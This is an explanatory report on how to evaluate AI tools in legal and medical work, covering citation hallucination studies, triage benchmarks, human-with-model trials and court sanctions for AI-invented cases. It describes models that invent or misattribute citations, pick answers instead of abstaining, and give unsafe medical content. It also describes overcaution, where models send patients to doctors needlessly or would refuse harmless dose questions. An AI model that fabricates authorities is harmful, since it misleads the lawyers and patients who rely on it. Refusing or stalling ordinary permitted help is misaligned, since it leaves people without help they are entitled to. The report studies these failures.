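In law, the most studied severe error is the false citation. The Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested three research tools that search legal databases before answering: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis had promised that all its linked citations were "hallucination-free". *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. General chatbots of the time hallucinated more often. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2 on questions about federal cases.

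Those figures are now out of date, but the improvement since then hasn't been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked over 8,000 citations. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 from late 2025.

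If each citation in a 20-citation brief had an independent 6.57% chance of being false, about 74% of such briefs would contain at least one false citation (1 − 0.9343²⁰). At 1.23%, about 22% would. False citations probably cluster in some briefs, so the real shares are likely lower, but even a small error rate per citation means someone has to check every brief.

The newest measurements suggest that good models rarely give false citations when they look up the law. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law. With a search tool, the 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations. Smaller models that seldom or never used the tool did much worse. Qwen3-8B, for example, made up 19.2% of the sections it cited.

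*NitiBench+* checks citations to sections of laws, and court decisions seem to be harder for models to cite accurately. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning* (2026) found that, in essays models wrote for the Japanese bar exam, 66.9% of references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of references to laws. A near-zero hallucination rate on Thai statutes is therefore weak evidence that a model will cite American cases accurately in a brief.

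These rates all depend on what counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or had a different name. A lawyer can catch either problem by looking up the case, but finding out that a real case doesn't support the claim takes longer because someone has to read it. In one filing Liu and colleagues describe, an attorney cited a real Pennsylvania decision for a requirement about proving the exact words of a defamatory statement, but the decision doesn't discuss that requirement.

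A citation can also support a claim in some cases but not others. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a real federal rule for a 30-day limit on appeals. That limit applies to most civil cases, but it is 60 days when the federal government is a party, and a criminal defendant usually has 14 days. The error would be harmless to someone suing the government, who would file early, but severe for a criminal defendant, who would miss the deadline.

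Unsupported claims are common in practice. A public tracker that Demir cites lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them (42%), someone cited a real authority for a claim it doesn't support.

### When a model should decline to answer

A research tool that can't find a case supporting the lawyer's point should report that it found none. Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, a dataset built from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to choose which of five *holdings*, or legal conclusions, the court attributed to that case. Demir added the option "none of these" to every item and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

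Most models still picked a holding. Among six generative models, the rate of wrong picks on these items ranged from 37.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 85.6% for GPT-4o-mini. All six were inexpensive, and those with a reasoning setting used the lowest, so stronger models might do better.

Demir also tested *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, the most cautious of them, wrongly picked a holding in 30.1% of the items without a right one. But it also chose "none of these" in 26.2% of the items that did have a right answer, while every generative model did so in fewer than 8%. Compared with Gemini, Jev avoided about 130 wrong citations but added more than 660 needless lookups, or at least five for each citation avoided. These figures leave out wrong choices on items where the right holding was present. Many firms would accept the extra lookups,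 because each takes minutes and a wrong citation can bring a fine.

Ordinary accuracy is inadequate here because it treats a wrong citation and an unnecessary "none of these" as equally bad. Demir instead multiplies the number of wrong citations by how many times worse one is than a needless lookup, then adds the number of needless lookups. The firm has to supply that multiplier, since nobody seems to have measured it.

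Some medical requests call for refusal because a full answer would be dangerous. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 such requests, including ones about overdoses and covert poisoning. It measured how often a model gave unsafe content, how often that content was specific enough to act on, whether the model's refusals held back the dangerous details, and whether it offered safe help instead. A person asking about a lethal dose should get help with the crisis as well as a refusal.

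GPT-5.3 gave unsafe content in 0.2% of its responses and the newer GPT-5.5 in 4.1%. Extra medical training sometimes raised the rate sharply. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 1.6%, while two versions with extra medical training had rates of 4.8% and 61.2%.

Every model's scores for refusing well and for offering safe help were within about three points of each other. The grader, GPT-5, may not have distinguished reliably between the two, so the results are weak evidence about which refusals were useful. A hospital would also need to test models on harmless questions that sound dangerous. This benchmark would count a model as safe even if it refused to tell a nurse the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen, which would make it useless on a ward.

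### How many error-free cases are enough

Severe errors are rare in good systems, so a test can easily miss them. If a model's true rate of severe errors is p, its chance of getting through n independent cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This rule of thumb gives the 0.45% limit for Darwin's 660 correct answers. With very few cases, the exact formula is better, and the first row below uses it.

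| Cases without an error | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10, as in the stroke benchmark | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,273, a perfect score on MedQA | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Fable 5's record of no critical mistakes on the stroke cases is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as one case in four. A perfect MedQA score would still be compatible with an error rate of about one question in 420. If only 100 of those questions were about drug doses, the upper limit on the rate of dose errors would be 3%.

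Showing that a model makes severe errors in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases requires testing it on about 30,000 cases with no severe errors. If it makes one, the test needs about 47,000 cases in total. Even a model with a true rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the target rate, would have only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a severe error.

Grading is the main obstacle. The 100 consultation cases from Stanford took 12,747 expert ratings, and 30,000 cases would take almost four million at the same rate per case. An AI grader is cheaper, but if it detects only half of the severe errors, the limit doubles to 6/n.

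The cases also have to be independent. Wu and colleagues expanded their 100 cases to 1,100 by adding ten variants of each, but a model that fails one version tends to fail the others. They put the correlation between results on the same case at 0.5 to 0.85. By the standard formula, the 1,100 versions provide about as much information as 183 independent cases at a correlation of 0.5 (1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.5)), and 116 at 0.85.

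Finally, the limit applies only to cases drawn from the same pool as the test cases. A model could handle 30,000 American stroke cases perfectly and then give a patient in Kagoshima 50% too much t-PA, because none of those cases called for Japan's lower dose. 30,000 correct answers to lawyers' questions about appeal deadlines would be little evidence of how well a model answers a tenant who leaves out the key date because they don't know it matters.

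## Testing the model together with the people who use it

A benchmark score doesn't show whether people will give a model the right facts or use its answer well, because the benchmark supplies the facts and nobody has to act on the answer. A tenant who leaves out the key date can get the wrong deadline even from a model that makes no errors about housing law. If the model prompts her for the date and gives the correct deadline, she may still misread it or trust a friend who told her something else. A lawyer using the same model would probably supply the date, but he might overrule a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

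For a professional who forms a view and then sees the model's answer, the effect depends on four numbers. Let h be the share of cases the person gets right alone, and m the share the model gets right. Let a be the chance that the person, when wrong, switches to a correct answer from the model, and b the chance that the person, when right, switches to a wrong one. If the two make their mistakes independently, the person's accuracy changes by:

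m × (1 − h) × a − (1 − m) × h × b

Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases and the model in 90%. If she accepts half of the model's useful corrections and half of its harmful ones, her accuracy rises by 7.5 points. If she accepts only a fifth of the useful corrections, the gain falls to less than one point, although the model is as good as before. A benchmark measures only m. (Doctors and models probably find many of the same cases hard, so useful corrections are likely to be rarer than the formula assumes.)

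### Four designs

Measuring the other numbers takes studies with people in them:

| Design | Chest-pain example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | People read a description of symptoms and decide whether to call an ambulance | Whether a model would help them |
| Model alone | The model reads the same description | What people would tell it, and what they would do with its answer |
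| Person with model | People discuss the description with the model, then decide | What they would do when they are frightened and in pain |
| Randomized assignment in real care | Clinics give the tool to a random half of their clinicians and follow the patients | Why it helped or failed, unless someone also studies the records |

A buyer mostly needs to compare people who have the model with people who have whatever they would otherwise use, such as a search engine. Random assignment makes that comparison fair, because clinicians who volunteer for a new tool may be more careful than those who don't. In clinics, researchers often randomly assign clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who learns something from the tool while treating one patient can't forget it when treating the next patient without AI.

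Studies also define success differently. Most measure the quality of a decision on paper, and very few measure whether patients got better.

### The Oxford trial

The best-known test with members of the public comes from the University of Oxford and is reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to act as if the problems were their own. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they had considered and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

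The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. They collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition came up in the chat | Relevant condition in the person's final answer |
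|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people in the control group as for people with a model. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing the right action, and about 43% of responses were correct overall.

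In the table, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell on average by about 26 percentage points between the model working alone and the chat, and by at least another 34 between the chat and the person's answer.

Missing information accounts for part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message left out important facts in 16 of them. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the sudden headache in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

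The second loss happened after the model had already mentioned the right condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a much smaller study, suggests why people struggle to pick out the correct suggestions. Five physicians saw clear differences in quality between the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three favorably and about the same.

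The choice of action matters more to a patient than the most quoted result, the gap between 95% and 34%. The gap in choosing the right action was smaller: the models alone did so only 56.3% of the time, and people using them at most 44.2%. Perfect communication would therefore have gained people roughly 12 points, and they would still have chosen the wrong action in more than four cases out of ten.

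Tests without human users didn't predict these results. The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers also had a second AI model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

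The participants were healthy, received £2.25 each and had nothing at stake. A real patient can feel new symptoms and has a strong reason to keep asking questions, but may also be too frightened to read carefully. All three models are now very old, and later ones are probably better at asking for missing facts. That might reduce the first loss but have little effect on the second.

*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a larger trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, tested a newer model. It enrolled 6,360 people, who used either DeepSeek or a search engine, and finished in July 2025. Veeva's listing of the trial describes comparisons with participants' own first guesses, with the model alone and with doctors' decisions. The first guesses are useful because they let researchers count the people who switched from a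 correct answer to a wrong one after using the model.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) led to headlines about underestimated emergencies. The researchers wrote the patients' messages themselves and entered them into ChatGPT Health between January 9 and 11, 2026, so nobody used it as a patient in the study. According to their log, the underlying model was a reasoning version of GPT-5 mini, a small model.

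The study used 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements such as lab results. Each version had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, added an obstacle to getting care, or included a remark that played down the symptoms. In each of the 960 replies, the product had to pick one letter, from A (stay home) to D (go to the emergency room now).

The 52% represents 33 errors in 64 replies. Of those errors, 28 were about an asthma attack and five were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. The researchers separately tested four classic emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 replies. Across all six emergencies, it underestimated the urgency in 33 of 192 replies, or about one in six.

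It was also often too cautious. When patients could safely stay home, it sent them to a doctor 65% of the time, and 95% of the time if the message had no measurements. This problem seems to be common. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes research by Marvin Kopka and colleagues in which almost all models recommended care more often than necessary, and newer models weren't automatically better.

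In borderline cases, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of replies when a remark played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% without the remark. These cases had two acceptable answers, so a changed recommendation could still be acceptable. Where the choice was between seeing a doctor within two days and going to the emergency room, 99.5% of replies stayed within the acceptable range.

ChatGPT Health can show a message that directs people to crisis help. In one scenario, a patient with suicidal thoughts had thought of a specific method. The message appeared in all 16 conversations without lab results and in none of the 16 with them, though lab results shouldn't make a difference here. The requirement to choose a letter can't explain the contrast, because it applied to both sets.

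An ordinary benchmark run could miss a failure like this because developers usually test models through the API, the connection that outside software uses. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) explains that ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and the API can answer the same question differently even when they run the same model version, because the instructions, tools and safeguards around the model differ.

### Repeating the test with newer models

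Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran one variant of each of the 60 descriptions through six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the message and whether the model had to answer with a letter. These are the shares of replies that underestimated the asthma and ketoacidosis cases:

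| | Model must choose a letter | Model answers in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Wording closer to a patient's | 20.8% | 50.0% |

Allowing natural answers made the measured results worse, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection implied. But the prose answers were better than their scores suggested. A typical reply on ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The two AI graders had to reduce this advice to one letter, and often chose C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours".

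In an earlier test by the same group, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in 0 of 25 replies when it had to choose a lettered answer, and in 25 of 25 when it could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded from that test that natural conversation restores performance, but have since withdrawn the general claim.

The repeat gives further reason to distrust the 52% figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The researchers couldn't test the product itself because it wasn't available in their region. The newer models also did only slightly better overall, choosing an acceptable level of urgency in 81.8% of replies to the original prompts, compared with ChatGPT Health's 80.0% on the same 60 descriptions.

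About 60% of the prose answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. The advice "go if your ketones are high", for example, depends on the patient having a meter, using it and understanding the reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice. That would test the model's questions fairly, but researchers would still need to study people to find out who checks their ketones.

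### AMIE and patients who answer questions

Doctors get much of the information they need for a diagnosis by asking patients questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history, before any examination or test, matched the final one.

Google built AMIE, a conversational medical system, to take a history as well as to answer questions. Google's researchers tested it with patient actors, people who learn a case and answer as the patient would. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, summarizes three such studies:

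| Study | Scenarios and doctors | Outcome | Doctors | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, 2025 | 159 scenarios, 20 primary care doctors | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 66% | 78% |
| Saab and colleagues, 2026 | Consultations with skin photos, heart tracings and documents, 19 doctors | Correct diagnosis in the top three | 68% | 80% |
| Liévin and colleagues, 2026 | 100 scenarios with several visits, 21 doctors | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |

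These studies test whether AMIE can get the facts from another person, which MedQA can't test. The systems ran on older Google models (PaLM 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash), so a current version might do even better.

The doctors were at a disadvantage because they had to consult by text chat, which was unfamiliar to them, and couldn't examine patients or hear their voices. The results are good evidence that AMIE can conduct a text consultation at least as well as a primary care doctor restricted to text, but they don't show that it would outperform the same doctor seeing patients in person.

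The actors also knew the details of their cases. An actor playing a patient with chest pain can mention arm pain as soon as AMIE asks about it, while a real patient may answer "no" because they blame it on gardening. The actors also had no treatment to follow afterwards, so the studies measured the quality of decisions, not health outcomes.

### Doctors who do worse than the model they use

In three randomized studies, doctors using a model did worse than the model alone, even though they could have copied its answers. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also summarizes these studies. Two are by Goh and colleagues and used GPT-4. The third, by McDuff and colleagues, used a version of PaLM 2 with extra training. The last column shows how much using the model closed the gap between the doctors and the model.

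| Task | Doctors | Cases | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Goh, 2024) | 50 | 6 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Deciding on care (Goh, 2025) | 92 | 5 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Listing possible diagnoses (McDuff, 2025) | 20 | 302 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

The share of the model's advantage that doctors gain varies too much to predict their results from the model's score. Doctors gained two points from an 18-point advantage in the first study, and seven points from an eight-point advantage in the second.

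A fourth example is a study by Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Bean and colleagues, in which radiologists with AI were no better at reading chest X-rays than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

These results cast doubt on the assumption that a professional working with a good model always does better than either alone. They don't show that hospitals should remove the doctor. When researchers test a model alone, they write the prompts themselves, and they may do it better than a doctor who is new to the tool. The cases are also tidy written summaries, and somebody had to examine the patient to produce each one.

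Less experienced users can gain a lot from a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, found that those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students had much more room to improve than the doctors in Goh's diagnosis study, who already scored 74%. The trial doesn't show whether the students would retain any of the improvement without the model.

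All these averages combine helpful changes with harmful ones. To measure the harmful ones separately, researchers can randomly assign doctors to see correct advice, deliberately wrong advice or no advice on the same cases, then compare the doctors who saw wrong advice with those who saw none. Without the no-advice group, hard diagnoses that some doctors would have missed anyway would look like overreliance.

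### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes for mistakes. Penda has tested the tool in real care more thoroughly than almost anyone has tested a medical language model.

The analysis Kucharski describes covered an early version, which clinicians had to open themselves. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 also appeared in the clinician's final notes.

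This is evidence of overreliance, but it does not come from an experiment, and some clinicians may have had the same bad idea before they saw the tool's advice. The rate of harmful advice also depends on who rates it. Penda's own staff had reviewed 100 random cases from the early version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice by the staff's standard, a sample of 100 would have included none only about three times in 10,000, so the two panels must have judged harm differently.

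Penda then redesigned the tool to run in the background. It shows green when it finds no problem and yellow for a moderate concern. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to read it before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

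Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of their visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians had rated only the notes, and a tool that reminds a clinician to write down a symptom can improve the note without changing the care. GPT-4.1 also rated the visits and found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the 13% the physicians found. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI.

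A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), had patients' health as its main outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They counted *treatment failures* within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned trip to a hospital, or harm from a missed diagnosis.

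Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77. The 95% interval, 0.55 to 1.08, included 1, which means no effect, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. As in the earlier study, notes from clinicians with the tool got better ratings for diagnosis and treatment plans.

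The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and their results make an effect that large unlikely. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 32,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2.0% to 1.5%, if patients of the same clinician resemble each other as much as the researchers assumed. That reduction would still be worthwhile for a tool that costs four cents per patient.

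The trial also shows how clinicians responded to advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as safe and appropriate and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716 cases, and at least 634 of those involved advice it had rated as safe and appropriate. In the formula above, a was low, and clinicians ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

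The researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went to the hospital, compared with 17 in the other group, but those numbers are too small to rule out a rare danger. The clinics also had unusually good quality control for the region, so the tool might help more where care is worse. A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but clinicians wouldn't necessarily follow it more often.

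### Lawyers and legal research tools

In a follow-up to a February 2025 report, Vals AI tested three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT against lawyers who did their research in the traditional way. According to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, all four products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of one another. Counsel Stack came first, and the legal products scored higher than ChatGPT overall.

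The three largest legal research platforms are missing from the ranking. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part, and vLex agreed to enter its Vincent AI tool but withdrew before publication. A law firm that already pays for one of these platforms learns nothing about it from the ranking. The published scores may also be higher than the market average, because vendors that expect to do badly have a reason to decline or withdraw.

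The comparison also covers only two of the four designs, the person alone and the model alone. It supports the claim that these products can answer research questions more accurately than lawyers working without AI. But most firms would give the tool to a lawyer, and the medical studies show that a person using a tool can do worse than the tool alone. The lawyer might distrust a correct answer, or put a citation the tool invented into a court filing.

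To measure this, a firm could randomly assign its lawyers to research the same questions with the tool or with their usual databases. Reviewers who don't know which lawyers had the tool could then grade the memos and look up every citation. The firm should also record how long each memo took, including checking, because a tool that halves research time may save no time overall if someone has to verify 20 cases.

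A company that wants to advise the public needs a test closer to the Oxford trial. It could give volunteers an eviction notice and a description of a tenant's situation, then ask half of them to use the chatbot and half to use a search engine. If 40% of people with a search engine would find the right deadline, about 390 people per group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% with the chatbot. The notice should look like a real one, with the date of service on the second page, so that the volunteers have to decide whether to mention it.

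## What has happened in courts, clinics and consumer services

Trials cover only the tools and situations that researchers choose. Once a product is in wide use, evidence also comes from court orders, regulators' updates, doctors' case reports and lawsuits. These records can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but they seldom show how common a failure is, because usually nobody has counted how often the product was used. They also include few successes, since a judge may write an order about a brief that cites an invented case but has no reason to write one when all the citations are correct.

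### Invented cases in court filings

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers had limited access to a research database, so they asked ChatGPT for precedents and filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings.

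Testing the model's citations would have revealed this problem. In Liu and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the citations from GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's model at the time, were false. An exam score would not have revealed it, since GPT-4 passed its simulated bar exam that same spring. The model made the error, but looking up any one of the six cases would have exposed it.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started the database in April 2025. By November 23, 2026 it held 2,334 cases, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. An entry generally means that a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI tool made up. Many entries are only warnings, so this is not a list of 2,334 sanctions. (A smaller tracker, which Lee (2026) describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes suspected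 cases as well as confirmed ones.)

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, but that more than 800 cases involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries on October 12, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, and the median amount in orders that gave a dollar figure was $3,000.

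This split doesn't show that people without lawyers are more careless with AI, because nobody knows how many people in either group use it. But they have less chance of catching its mistakes. Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers can't search commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, which sells software to law firms, turns the count into a rate by comparing 955 US entries with roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023. The result is about one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio notes that this includes only the errors someone caught. The 40 million is also the wrong denominator, since many of those cases probably involved no AI. If 1% of them had a filing drafted with AI, and courts noticed one in ten of the filings with invented material, the rate would be about one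 in 42 cases with an AI-drafted filing. So the 955 entries could mean that hallucinations are very rare or fairly common.

The quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 cases to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter, which isn't over. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he told Robert that he doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem. He may well be right about the models, but judges may also have stopped writing about a familiar problem, and lawyers may be checking more. Lawyers are still making the mistake, though, and Vaquill found 361 US entries involving them for 2026 by mid-October, compared with 207 for all of 2025.

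A fall in cases would be more impressive if AI use had grown over the same period, and it probably has. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. The estimate is rough. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, so the researchers calibrated theirs against known hallucination cases. Complaints also mostly set out facts, so a model has fewer chances to invent a precedent in them than in briefs.

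### Two suspensions in 2026

In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practicing before it for six months. Their opening brief in an asylum case cited two nonexistent decisions, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The lawyers called these typographical errors and asked to substitute two real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Neither real case supports the points in the brief.

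The two lawyers' firm had banned generative AI. Law graduates without licenses wrote the legal arguments, and the firm told them to check their own citations. No licensed lawyer read the cases before the brief was filed, and the government's lawyers didn't flag the invented cases in their answer. The two lawyers eventually conceded that a brief writer had probably used AI. If so, the writer also failed to catch the cases the model invented. A benchmark could have shown that a model sometimes invents cases, but not that the firm's ban would lead everyone to assume there was nothing to look for.

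The Ninth Circuit stressed that it was punishing the lawyers for filing unchecked work and then giving false explanations, not for using AI. It wrote that an early admission might have earned a lesser sanction. The length of a suspension is therefore a poor measure of how bad the model's error was. The clients still won their petition. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals later barred one of the two lawyers from appearing in immigration courts for six months as well.

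The second suspension came on November 24, when the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney whose brief in a suit against the city cited four nonexistent cases and misrepresented seven real ones. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), a federal judge ordered her to produce the four cases, and she sent 1,395 pages of case law that didn't include them. She was also suspended for neglecting other clients, one of whom won a $625,000 malpractice judgment.

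### Errors that looking up a citation doesn't catch

Newer tools invent fewer cases, but they still cite real cases for claims those cases don't support. The Ninth Circuit warned that these errors, which are harder to spot, may be more dangerous than invented cases. In research by Harvey that Hicks describes, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily when writing briefs, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. For example, a model drafting a tenant's brief might concede that her landlord served the eviction notice on time when the date of service was her best defense.

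Tools made for lawyers don't remove the problem. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal, Sixth Circuit judges became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI product. The court then found three problematic citations in the briefs, according to its account reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The lawyer admitted using AI, and the court removed him from the appeal and refused to pay him for his work on it, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

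It is hard to tell from the database which tools are worst. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. About half of the 117 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear most often just because more people use it.

The database is also a skewed sample of errors. On Legal Research Bench, far more answers failed on the central legal conclusion than on a bad citation alone. Fake citations are common in court records partly because a clerk can find one in a minute. A judge who reads a brief with a missing argument has no reason to suspect AI, and may think the client had a weak case. A firm that treated the database as its list of risks would check that every case exists but could miss errors in the legal conclusion, which are more common.

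### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, to test whether AI could renew prescriptions by itself. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved program of its kind in the US. A patient asks online to renew a drug that a licensed professional has already prescribed, and the system can renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days.

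Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the AI system can renew prescriptions for 191 drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number at 192 and mentions drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't renew injectable or controlled drugs, start a new prescription or change a treatment plan.

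Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still reviewing every case, although headlines can give the impression that no doctor is involved. The plan has three phases. In the first, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This phase covers the first 250 patients, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits. In the second, Doctronic checks 10% of cases, and in the third it checks a random sample. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician in all three phases.

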